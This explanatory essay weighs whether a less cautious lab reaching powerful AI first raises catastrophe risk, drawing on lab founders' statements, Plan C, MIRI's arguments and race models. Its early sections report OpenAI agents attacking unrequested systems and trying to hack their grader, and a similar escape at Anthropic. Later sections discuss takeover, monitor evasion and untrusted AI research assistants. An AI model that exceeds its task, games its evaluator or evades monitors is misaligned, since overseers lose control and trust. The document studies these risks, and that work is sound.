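# Would it be worse if a less cautious lab reached powerful AI first?

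## What is being compared, and where does the claim come from?

Several companies are competing to build artificial intelligence (AI) that matches or exceeds the best human experts. Some people who study the dangers of AI argue that it matters a great deal which company succeeds first, because a winner that took less care over safety than its rivals would put everyone at greater risk. Versions of this argument recur in the early history of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the competing companies. Critics answer that even a careful winner would hold dangerous power, or that companies that act on the argument speed up the race.

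A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of ability yet reached. Powerful AI means AI that matches or exceeds top human experts in most fields and can do AI research itself. Because such a system can help build its own successor, its owner may soon have an even more capable one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Quartz explained as millions of systems, smarter than Nobel laureates, working together at machine speed. Many writers instead use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The two terms overlap heavily, and neither has a precise threshold.

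A lab's lead is the time a rival would need to match that lab's current abilities, including those of its unreleased models. If a rival will need until May to match what another lab's best internal model could do in January, the lead is four months. Outsiders can only estimate the lead because they can't see unreleased models. Company valuations are a poor guide because they reflect what investors expect to earn. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, put Anthropic's valuation that April at $800 billion, level with OpenAI's, but those figures don't show how many months apart the labs are.

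### The catastrophes at stake

The argument concerns catastrophe rather than ordinary harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rulebook for managing dangerous models, uses the word only for the most severe outcomes, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Three kinds of catastrophe come up repeatedly.

Loss of control is a catastrophe in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them. It would be a failure of alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend, including when nobody is checking. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a small-scale warning from earlier that year, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried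 to hack the grader evaluating their performance. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the entire internet.

Misuse means that outsiders use a lab's models to cause mass harm, either through its products or by stealing the model itself. Anthropic's policy sets one threshold for models that could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree make and deploy a chemical or biological weapon. It sets a higher threshold for models that could replace one of the few hundred specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to design a new chemical or biological weapon.

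In a power seizure, a person, company or government uses AI to gain control that others can no longer check. This threat may come from inside the lab. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate AI research, every frontier developer restrict what its own staff can do with its models, "up to and including the company’s CEO". A lab that is excellent at preventing accidents could still be a bad place to concentrate that much power. A lead for the more careful lab could therefore lower some of the three risks and raise others, so the comparison has to consider all three together.

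### What makes a lab cautious

A lab's caution has three parts: its leaders seeing the risk of catastrophe, their willingness to accept delay or lost revenue to lower it, and the lab's competence at safety work. A lab can have any one of these without the others.

Seeing the risk is the least demanding form of caution. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's models, once told the philosopher Nick Bostrom that political systems would use AI to terrorize people. Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, and Hinton replied that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". *The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby's 2026 biography of DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, recounts the exchange, and the account here comes from a post about the book on the forum LessWrong, titled *Book review*. A company can also see the risk and continue, because of commercial pressure rather than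 curiosity.

A lab may accept delay and then waste it. Time helps only if the lab can find and fix what is wrong with its models, and good intentions do not guarantee that. Amodei acknowledged that incidents similar to OpenAI's, though less severe, had happened at Anthropic, which has worried about such things since it began. Conversely, a lab whose leaders think catastrophe is a fantasy might still run tight security and test its models well because large customers insist. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, allows that there may be some profit in safe AI if customers demand it or labs fear costly regulation.

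This makes it hard to say which lab is "less cautious." One lab may talk about the danger constantly but ship quickly, while another rarely mentions it but has better engineers. The comparison only makes sense if one lab is less cautious on balance, and people who agree on every fact about two labs could still rank them in opposite orders because they weigh the elements of caution differently.

### The two worlds

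Suppose two labs are close to building powerful AI, and one is more cautious than the other. In one world the more cautious lab arrives first and the less cautious lab follows. In the other world they arrive in the opposite order. Everything else is the same: the date of the first arrival, the length of the winner's lead, the laws in force, the rivals further back, and what researchers know about alignment. The claim is then an inequality between two probabilities:

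P(catastrophe | less cautious lab first) > P(catastrophe | more cautious lab first)

"Catastrophe" covers all three kinds, whoever causes them. If the more cautious lab wins, the less cautious one still reaches the same ability some months later, with the same habits, and any disaster it then causes also counts. A cautious winner lowers the total risk of catastrophe only if its own system is less likely to cause a disaster in the meantime, or if it uses its position to make the other lab's later arrival safer.

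The date has to stay fixed for a similar reason. Comparing a careful lab that wins soon, after a sprint, with a careless lab that would have got there years later mixes the effect of care with the effect of speed, and extra years of alignment research could easily matter more than having a more careful winner. The inequality also sets no minimum size for the difference, so a fraction of a percentage point would make the claim true but justify very little.

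Even a large difference between the two worlds above would not settle whether the careful lab should exist, because the alternative to founding it may be a third world with one fewer competitor. It also would not settle whether an existing careful lab should try to lead, since trying has effects even if the lab fails. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The difference would also leave open whether anyone should build powerful AI at all. Amodei regards a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". A campaigner for a worldwide ban would disagree, but could still accept that it would be worse if a less cautious lab got there first, just as someone who opposes a nuclear power station can prefer that a competent company run it.

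### How the labs' founders put it

The question predates most of the companies now building advanced AI. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* summarizes a 2009 study that asked experts how likely a bad outcome for society would be if the first AGI came from an open-source project, the United States military, or a private company focused on profit. The study asked about types of organization rather than particular labs.

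DeepMind began in 2010 with, in Google DeepMind's words, "an interdisciplinary approach to building general AI systems". When Google merged it with another research team in 2023, the Google DeepMind announcement described developing more capable systems "safely and responsibly". The reasoning about rivals comes from Mallaby's account, which is second-hand but more revealing. According to the passages in *Book review*, Hassabis shared the assumption that a "singleton", a single project with no serious competitor, offered "the best shot at safe AI". He imagined gathering elite scientists in a secluded research center to work on nothing else. This goes further than the claim about two labs, because it favors having only one.

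OpenAI's founding in December 2015 ended that hope. Elon Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman both backed OpenAI after attending a meeting of DeepMind's safety board and hearing its plans. In May 2015, Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, had emailed Musk that almost certainly nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014. OpenAI (2015) wrote publicly in *Introducing OpenAI* that when human-level AI came within reach, the world would need a "leading research institution" that put a good result for everyone ahead of its own interests. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI later published, Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before releasing any technology that might endanger humanity.

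So each group saw itself as the one to trust with powerful AI, and OpenAI's founders were less afraid of an accident at DeepMind than of what its owner might do if it succeeded. *OpenAI email archives from Musk v Altman*, a compilation of messages released in that lawsuit, includes an email to Musk from his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They wrote that part of OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and they shared Musk's concern that Hassabis could create one. They added that it would be a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk himself could become a dictator if he chose to.

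In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it feared that late-stage AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

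The clause is about as clear a statement of the claim as any lab has written. It treats a careful rival's victory as better than a close race, even a race OpenAI might win. It applies only to careful rivals, so OpenAI kept the right to go on racing against a careless one. Its weakness is that the charter named no outside judge of whether a competitor was value-aligned or safety-conscious, and a company deep in a race has a strong incentive to decide that its competitors are not. Besides promising to stop competing under certain conditions, OpenAI committed in the same document to being "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", on the ground that policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

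OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later repeated the idea as a commitment to help other organizations advance safety instead of racing them. *Our principles* (Altman, April 2026) contains no such promise, as Desmarais reported at the time. It replaces the promise with a looser expectation that there will be periods when OpenAI needs to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". Altman also prefers a future in which people hold power over superintelligence in a decentralized way to one in which a handful of companies control it, which suggests that a win by a careful lab is not the outcome to hope for.

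Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021, and its version of the claim is conditional. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith call the company's existence "a calculated bet". If someone will build powerful AI anyway, the company would rather have "safety-focused labs at the frontier" than leave that position to developers who care less about safety. In its scaling policy, Anthropic applies similar reasoning to a pause, arguing that if one developer stopped to put protections in place while others pressed on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

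"At the frontier" is a weaker phrase than "first", and Amodei relied on that difference in November 2026. According to him, Anthropic was founded on the theory that a careful company could lower the overall risk from AI compared with a world without it, partly through a "race to the top" in which a careful and successful lab pushes its competitors to adopt better safety practices. He denied that this meant "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". Read strictly, this is a defense of Anthropic's existence and influence, and it could hold even if Anthropic never came first. Amodei does talk about coming first when he discusses countries, though, saying that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

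Amodei also writes in his essay that the risks of AI "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who ...", and every version of the claim needs this premise. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and rejects the idea that the chance of disaster is fixed. If it were fixed, it would make no difference which lab built powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts his view more than he argues for it. The complaint is fair for loss of control, because if no lab could solve alignment, the careful one would fail along with the rest. The order of arrival might still matter for misuse and power seizure, which depend heavily on whom a lab lets use its models, and for what.

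## Why might a careful leader make catastrophe less likely?

Amodei's claim that the risks depend on the builders' choices is one of four premises behind the hope for a careful winner. In full, the argument runs like this:

1. Someone will build powerful AI soon, whatever any one lab does.
2. The choices of the lab that gets there first shape the result.
3. A careful lab would use its lead for safety.
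4. Using the lead that way would lower the risk of catastrophe by a worthwhile amount.

The comparison between the two worlds doesn't depend on the claim that powerful AI is coming anyway, since both worlds already contain it. That claim is needed to turn a preference for the careful lab into a reason to act. If a careful lab could prevent powerful AI altogether by staying out of the race, who comes first would be the wrong thing to worry about. The comparison does depend on the other three claims. If the winner's choices made no difference, the careful lab spent its lead on products, or the extra time achieved nothing, catastrophe would be about equally likely in both worlds.

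### Is powerful AI coming anyway?

The claim that powerful AI will arrive soon became easier to defend during 2026. Early in the year, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI at about 25% within three years and 50% within eight. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #193* that by November Anthropic had amended its share-offering filing to warn that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Such progress would come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable successors.

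The claim that one lab's choices make little difference is harder to defend, because labs watch each other. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) describes how one company could begin a pause alone. It would announce that it had stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments too. It would define the pause to suit its own teams, invite other companies and countries to adapt the definition, and move its researchers to alignment and product work instead of firing them. If nobody followed, it would start training again. If even one major rival joined, the first lab's choice would have mattered a good deal.

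The blogger Scott Alexander's *Against SURA* (2026) set off much of this debate. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", his name for the demand that careful labs stop now regardless of what anyone else does. In a later reply to critics, which Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. His defense of a careful winner is about what to do if nobody can get the mutual pause. The economics blogger Nicholas Decker warns in *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026) that if the leading companies paused now, the trailing ones would catch up, and companies would end up taking more risks.

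Irving's version limits that damage, since a lab that resumes after a few weeks has lost only those weeks of its lead. But on Alexander's account, the lead is what the careful lab is trying to save for later. So a weaker form of the premise still holds. No single lab can count on preventing powerful AI. A leading lab might delay it, but the attempt would use up time the lab could otherwise spend on safety later.

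### Any builder fails, or any builder succeeds

A careful leader might make catastrophe less likely because some of the risks depend directly on the developer's choices. Amodei argues that whether a stranger can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on which safeguards the developer puts in place and how it tests them. Whether people lose control of the model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can look inside it, and whether the company will hold it back when something looks wrong. The first lab to build powerful AI has the least evidence to guide these decisions, because nobody has yet run a system that capable.

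Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that none of those decisions would save anyone. The title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes careful developers. They also worked on *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which lays out the reasoning of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI argues that AI ability will not level off at the human level, and that a superintelligence, meaning an AI that substantially surpasses people at everything, is very likely to pursue goals, and very likely the wrong ones. In its view, an AI that strong with the wrong goals would be lethal, so with anything like today's methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction".

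No step in that chain depends on which company did the training. Careful and careless labs read the same research papers, and MIRI thinks both lack knowledge that nobody has, so diligence can't make up for it. Rapid progress makes this problem worse. Bensinger and colleagues point to the board game Go, where within a year programs went from never having won a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. If AI research advances that quickly, a careful lab will have very little time with systems of roughly human ability, which is when its care might do the most good.

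*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reviews events in the year since the book came out, including the attacks by OpenAI's agents and the similar incident at Anthropic. An escape at Anthropic, the supposedly careful company, is consistent with the idea that nobody knows how to control these systems. But it is also consistent with one lab being somewhat better at control than another and neither being good, so we can't tell from these incidents which is true.

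Most people who resist MIRI's conclusion do so because they are less certain. Mowshowitz is a fair example because he is a critic of the labs. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says he respects those who think alignment is close to hopeless in a race but isn't fully convinced. He thinks alignment under race conditions could be doomed, superintelligence could be a disaster even with alignment solved, or the whole problem could be difficult but very doable. Greenblatt puts the chance of AI takeover at around 40%, which is alarming but far from certain. Anyone with doubts like these has to care who wins, because in some of the worlds they think possible, the winner's competence decides the outcome.

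A careful leader may also be slightly safer even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A lab that looks for signs of this might find them in time, whereas one that considers the danger a fantasy won't look. This assumes that the signs would be visible before it was too late, and that the company would act on them with a fortune at stake.

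The opposite objection is that alignment is easy enough for any competent lab to solve. Hardly anyone defends this outright, but milder versions are common. *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously* lists the beliefs that would make Anthropic's strategy sensible, and the first is that aligning superintelligence is "probably not that hard to navigate". That belief supports the strategy only up to a point. If alignment is so easy that every lab will solve it, a careful lab does nothing extra to prevent loss of control, and the case for wanting it ahead has to rest on misuse and on who ends up holding power. The same list includes those concerns, as misuse by totalitarian regimes and rogue actors.

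Decker is closer to the easy end than most. He rejects the idea that a sufficiently powerful AI is inherently an existential danger, and sees no realistic path to AI killing everyone for at least the next three years. But he does fear an AI that behaves like a cancer, evading the AI systems that monitor it until it can cause havoc with biological weapons or convince governments that they are under nuclear attack. A company can reduce that danger by paying for more monitoring or by delaying when a situation looks risky. Both cost money, so Decker thinks companies need a lead and some market power to afford them, and he wants the people who would take these precautions to be ahead. Mechanize, a company recruiting software engineers, sponsored his post, though Decker says his views are independent of the company.

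A careful winner could make a large difference if the safety problems are neither easy nor too hard to solve. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic is great if the problems are hard "but within the range of what Anthropic's approaches can solve". If they are much harder than that, he thinks things look grim for everyone.

### Burning the lead

Alexander says a careful lab that was months ahead would follow a strategy he calls Plan C, which is meant for a world that fails to agree on a global pause. He prefers Plan A, the pause itself, which would ideally last decades. He takes the label "Plan C" from a set of plans by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and lumps several of those plans together.

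Under Plan C, the companies that take alignment seriously stay as far ahead as they can. They improve their models until the models are almost superintelligent, then stop. If there are several such companies, they agree to stop together. They then do alignment research for as long as their lead over the nearest careless company lasts. Shortly before that company catches up, they release a superintelligence that they hope is aligned. People call using the lead for safety "burning" it.

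How long a careful company can pause without losing its lead depends on how far ahead it is of the nearest company that keeps going. In Alexander's examples, a single careful company six months ahead of everyone else can pause for six months, while two careful companies that are two months ahead of the next competitor can pause for two months, but only if both take part. If one refuses, the other may have no lead at all, because its closest rival is still developing AI. This is why Alexander wants the careful labs to agree on the pause among themselves, and why his plan works better with one careful company far in front than with three close together.

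Alexander favors leaving the safety work until the most dangerous moment because AI systems can help with it by then. Suppose, to make up a figure, that AI systems on the brink of superintelligence do alignment work ten times as fast as today's staff. A three-month pause at that point would yield thirty months of research at today's pace, while the same pause now would yield three. A late pause also lets the lab experiment on models that closely resemble the ones it fears, instead of guessing what they will be like. The lab can't pause both early and late, because its lead is gone once rivals catch up.

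Waiting has obvious dangers, and Alexander himself calls the plan dangerous. He says it depends on persuading companies to take alignment seriously, getting those companies as far ahead as possible, making sure they actually slow down and use up their lead, and giving them alignment teams good enough to use the time. The cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin complains in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026) that in practice the plan amounts to the argument that "we are the good guys" and so should accelerate.

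In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), the LessWrong writer CA23 thinks that Anthropic is already following something close to this plan. CA23 infers from the company's behavior that it intends to race to the most capable AI it believes it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research. Anthropic would then let AI systems improve themselves until they reach superintelligence, and gamble on a "pivotal act", a single drastic step that would end the danger from everyone else's AI. CA23 grants that this is one of very few fully worked-out plans for reaching lasting safety, but considers it deeply flawed.

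CA23's first objection to pausing at that point is that the leader will have little lead to use up, probably less than a month. With the hypothetical tenfold speed-up, a month would allow ten months' worth of alignment research, which is a real but small benefit for having raced at full speed.

A lab pauses at this stopping point because it can still control its models but has not yet aligned them, which also means it can't fully trust the AIs it is relying on for research. More capable AIs do more useful work, but it is harder for people to tell whether that work is honest. Greenblatt makes a related point that systems far beyond human ability may act in ways people can't understand even after substantial investigation. As he understands it, the companies that think about these difficulties at all mainly hope to automate safety research along the way, which he thinks could fail in various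 ways.

The lab also has to know where the limit of its control lies. It could stop too early and miss out on help it could have had, or stop too late and lose control. With a rival a month behind, it has a strong incentive to judge that it can still control the next model. Even if it pauses at the right moment, someone could steal its best model, which would erase its lead in a day. Greenblatt thinks security at AI companies is weak enough for the most capable adversaries to steal a model easily.

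These points are a stronger argument against relying on the plan than against preferring the careful lab, because a less cautious company would reach the same limit and presumably continue past it. But they still reduce the benefit of a careful leader. CA23 describes a much worse position than the half a year of calm research with brilliant and loyal assistants that a supporter of Plan C might imagine.

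### Would a careful lab really stop?

Plan C depends on a company giving up revenue, and perhaps giving up winning the race, just when both are closest, and the record so far is not encouraging. In 2023, the heads of the leading labs signed a public statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. According to *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* (rahulxyz, 2026), they have since done "approximately zero things" resembling a slowdown, and even after endorsing one in 2026 they kept releasing models that seem to beat previous records. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

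Anthropic has since said that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this absurdly inadequate. He had earlier compared the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 50. After reading the details, he decided that slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison.

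A defender of Plan C could answer that, under the plan, careful labs keep going until the danger is close. A company that intended to burn its lead would still be releasing strong models and staying in front, much as Anthropic is now. So the lack of a large pause to date doesn't show that there will never be one.

But a company that never intended to stop would look the same. The test of whether it will stop comes only once, near the end, when it is too late to replace the company with another. Until then, outsiders can check whether the lab makes commitments that would be embarrassing or illegal to break, and whether it rehearses stopping, though this is weaker evidence. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, views the 14 days more favorably than Häggström does, roughly because they give Anthropic practice at holding a model back. Alexander rightly treats the willingness to stop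 as something people must work to secure rather than assume.

### How much would the time buy?

In a response to *The Adolescence of Technology*, an earlier essay by Amodei, Greenblatt estimated the risk of AI takeover if Anthropic were three months ahead, a lead he described as optimistic for the company. He thought the risk would still be high, perhaps around 20%. He expected it to be substantially lower if Anthropic had a lead of two or three years and spent it well on safety, but he didn't think such a lead was likely.

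Greenblatt puts the risk of disaster at about 40% overall, and at 20% if Anthropic, as a careful lab, has a three-month lead. These estimates don't show that an Anthropic lead halves the danger. The 40% is an average over every way things might go, including those in which Anthropic leads, and a world where it has a three-month lead might be luckier in other respects. As one commenter on Greenblatt's post came close to saying, we would need to compare Anthropic three months ahead with Anthropic three months behind, and he gave no figure for the second case. His estimates do suggest that the length of the lead matters a great deal.

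Lifland is more pessimistic about short leads. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China. He doesn't think researchers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even if companies use AI to speed up the work as they plan to.

He and the supporters of Plan C disagree mainly about that last clause. To get five years of research out of a one-month pause, AI systems would have to make alignment work sixty times as fast. Someone who finds that plausible can hope for a lot from a short lead, while someone who thinks much of the work consists of slow experiments, or of insights that can't be produced on demand, will expect little more than a month of ordinary progress.

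Still, a careful lab's winning could matter even if it didn't make the risk "very small", as long as it made AI appreciably safer than its rival would. If a careful winner cut the risk from 50% to 45%, the change would be worth having, even though the world would remain in terrible danger. If the catastrophe is extinction, each percentage point represents about 80 million expected deaths among people now alive.

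### A worked example

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how these disagreements are related. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that making powerful AI safe is easy, a 0.4 chance that it is moderately hard, and a 0.3 chance that it is very hard. In each case, the risk of catastrophe depends on which of two labs builds powerful AI first. The arrival date is the same either way. The calculation excludes the risk of power seizure, which doesn't depend on how hard the technical problem is.

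| How hard safety is | Chance | Risk if the careful lab is first | Risk if the other lab is first | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.3 | 2% | 4% | 0.6 points |
| Middling | 0.4 | 20% | 50% | 12.0 points |
| Very hard | 0.3 | 95% | 97% | 0.6 points |
| All cases | 1.0 | 37.1% | 50.3% | 13.2 points |

Multiplying the risk in each case by the chance of that case and adding the results gives a total risk of 0.6 + 8 + 28.5 = 37.1% if the careful lab wins, and 1.2 + 20 + 29.1 = 50.3% if the other lab wins. The risk is therefore 13.2 percentage points lower, or about a quarter lower, if the careful lab wins.

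Twelve of those 13.2 points come from the middling case. When safety is easy, the other lab's risk is double the careful lab's, but both are so low that the difference hardly matters. When safety is very hard, both labs almost certainly fail. So most of the argument over whether a careful winner matters is about how likely the middling case is, and people who agree on every fact about the labs can still disagree about that. If *m* is the chance of the middling case, the overall gap is 2 + 28*m* percentage points, because the gap is 30 points in that case and 2 points otherwise. For someone who shares the outlook of Yudkowsky and Soares and sets *m* at 0.05, the gap is 3.4 points. For someone who is confident that the problem is hard but solvable and sets *m* at 0.8, it is 24.4 points.

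Of the careful lab's 37.1 points of risk, 28.5 come from the very hard case, where its care achieves almost nothing. Making that case less likely would help whichever lab won. If better research moved ten percentage points of probability from the very hard case to the middling one, the risk would fall by 7.5 points with the careful lab in front and by 4.7 with the other.

The table's figures also depend on the careful lab behaving as its supporters hope. If there is an even chance that it abandons its caution near the end and acts just as its rival would have, its risk rises to 43.7%, which halves its 13.2-point advantage.

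## Does being ahead let a developer be more careful?

The table of invented risks was based on the assumption that the careful lab would be safer if it came first. One common reason for thinking so is that safety work takes time, and a lab with a rival close behind has none to spare. But that reasoning applies to any lab with a lead, including a careless one. If a lead makes any lab more careful, the length of the lead might matter more than which lab has it. Researchers have built simple mathematical models of such races. Their numbers aren't forecasts, but the models make it easier to see which assumptions the conclusion depends on.

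### A race in which safety costs speed

Much of this work builds on a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a fixed capability, which stands for its talent, money and other resources. Each then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds AI first.

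The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. A winner that chose 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster that ruins every team. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins as long as the AI is safe, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. OpenAI's founders had high enmity in this sense, because they worried less about an accident at DeepMind than about what its owner might do if DeepMind succeeded.

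Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability. The race then comes down to the two most capable teams, the leader and the follower. Call the gap between their capabilities *D* and the leader's safety *s*. The follower can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. It would then win, and succeed with a probability of about *s* − *D*, so that is what overtaking is worth to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − *e* with probability *s*. The follower is indifferent when these are equal:

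*s* − *D* = (1 − *e*)*s*, which gives *s* = *D*/*e*

The follower does better by overtaking if the leader chooses more safety than *D*/*e*, but below that level it would rather lose than take the risk it needs to win. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without being overtaken, because its payoff from winning equals the chance that its AI works. It therefore chooses the smaller of 1 and *D*/*e*.

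If the leader has a capability of 0.9, the follower has 0.6, and enmity is 0.5, the leader divides the capability gap of 0.3 by the enmity and chooses a safety of 0.6. To overtake, the follower would have to drop its own safety to just below 0.3, so overtaking would be worth no more than the 0.3 (half of 0.6) it gets by standing aside. If the leader chose a safety of 0.8 instead, the follower could overtake with a safety just under 0.5, which is better than the 0.4 it would get by standing aside.

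At a safety level of 0.6, the leader has a 40% chance of causing a disaster. With a gap of 0.1 the risk would be 80%, and with no gap disaster would be certain. With a gap of 0.5 or more, the leader could choose complete safety. So in this model being ahead lets a developer be more careful, and the same lead allows more safety when enmity is low.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average risk before anyone knows how large the gap will be. They assumed that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum. A high maximum means that capability matters a lot compared with cutting corners. They did this for teams that know nobody's capability (including their own), for teams that know only their own, and for teams that know everyone's. With the maximum set at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

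| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more risk. When teams know one another's capabilities, this is because a larger field is more likely to include a team just behind the leader. The average gap between the top two is a third of the maximum capability with two teams and a sixth with five. Adding a team that is far behind makes no difference, since the leader only has to worry about its closest rival. More teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

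Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know how strong they are. Cutting corners can help a team win a close race, but a team that doesn't know its own strength can't tell whether the race is close. The researchers thought this situation described AI research fairly well in 2013, when organizations knew their resources but not how hard AI was or which approach would work.

It is less clear whether teams should reveal their capabilities to one another. In the table, openness lowers the risk for two teams from 56% to 42% when the maximum capability is 1 and enmity is 0.5, but raises it from 33% to 42% when the maximum is 2 and enmity is 1. However, a lab that wants to use its lead to improve safety has to know that it has one and roughly how big it is.

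### A rival that hates to lose

All the teams in this model have the same enmity. Armstrong and colleagues mention in a footnote that it could vary between teams, but they don't pursue this. The following extension lets enmity vary, because a careful lab and a reckless one are unequal teams.

The follower's decision depends on its own enmity, so the algebra above still holds if *e* is the follower's enmity. The leader's safety becomes *D* divided by the follower's enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The leader's own enmity would matter only if the leader ever preferred to let the follower win, and it never does. A follower that overtakes must have a safety at least *D* below the leader's, so the leader would be giving up its own victory for a riskier one by its rival.

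Suppose a mild lab has an enmity of 0.5, a hostile lab has an enmity of 1, and whichever leads is 0.3 ahead. If the mild lab leads, the highest safety level it can choose without the hostile lab overtaking it is 0.3/1 = 0.3. If the hostile lab leads, it can go as high as 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, because the mild lab is more willing to lose. The chance of disaster is therefore 70% if the mild lab leads and 40% if the hostile lab leads.

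If a less cautious lab differs from its rival only in how much it hates to lose, the world is safer with that lab ahead, which is the opposite of what supporters of a careful winner expect. The lab wants to avoid a disaster as much as its rival does, so it has good reason to be careful once it is well ahead. When it is behind, it makes a disaster more likely by forcing the leader to hurry.

One reason not to take the model too literally is that it ends when the first team builds its AI, so it leaves out any catastrophe the follower causes later. It also leaves out the possibility that a lab seizes power. A lab that regards a rival's safe success as a disaster may be a poor choice to hold power over everyone else.

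Still, the result suggests that the careful lab's safety could depend on how its rivals feel about losing, which other people can change. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the original model a pledge that the winner will give a fixed share of its winnings to good causes, so losers have less reason to mind losing. If both labs pledge half the prize to causes they value as highly as their own profits, an enmity of 1 falls to an effective 0.5. With a gap of 0.3, the leader's safety then rises from 0.3 to 0.6. The pledge helps less if the labs value the causes less.

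### A lab that sees no danger

A lab can also be reckless because it misjudges the risk. In the model, a hostile leader uses its whole lead to take precautions because it knows exactly how dangerous its AI is. A lab that thinks catastrophe is impossible believes that winning is worth 1 at any level of safety, so it will take no precautions if they cost even a little money.

If this lab is ahead, the actual level of safety is zero and disaster is certain, however long its lead is. A careful leader with this lab behind it is under as much pressure as before, because the follower would drop its safety to zero to win. The leader therefore has to keep its own safety down to 0.3 to stay ahead. The table compares the two kinds of recklessness, again with a gap of 0.3.

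| What makes the other lab reckless | Safety if the careful lab leads | Safety if the reckless lab leads |
|---|---|---|
| It hates to lose | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| It sees no danger | 0.3 | 0 |

A lab may be reckless because it fears losing the race, even though it understands the danger, or because it doesn't believe in the danger. The two kinds of lab are equally bad when they are behind, but they would use a lead differently. The argument that any lab would be careful if it had the time is roughly right for the first kind, but it fails for the second, which would see no reason to spend the extra time on safety.

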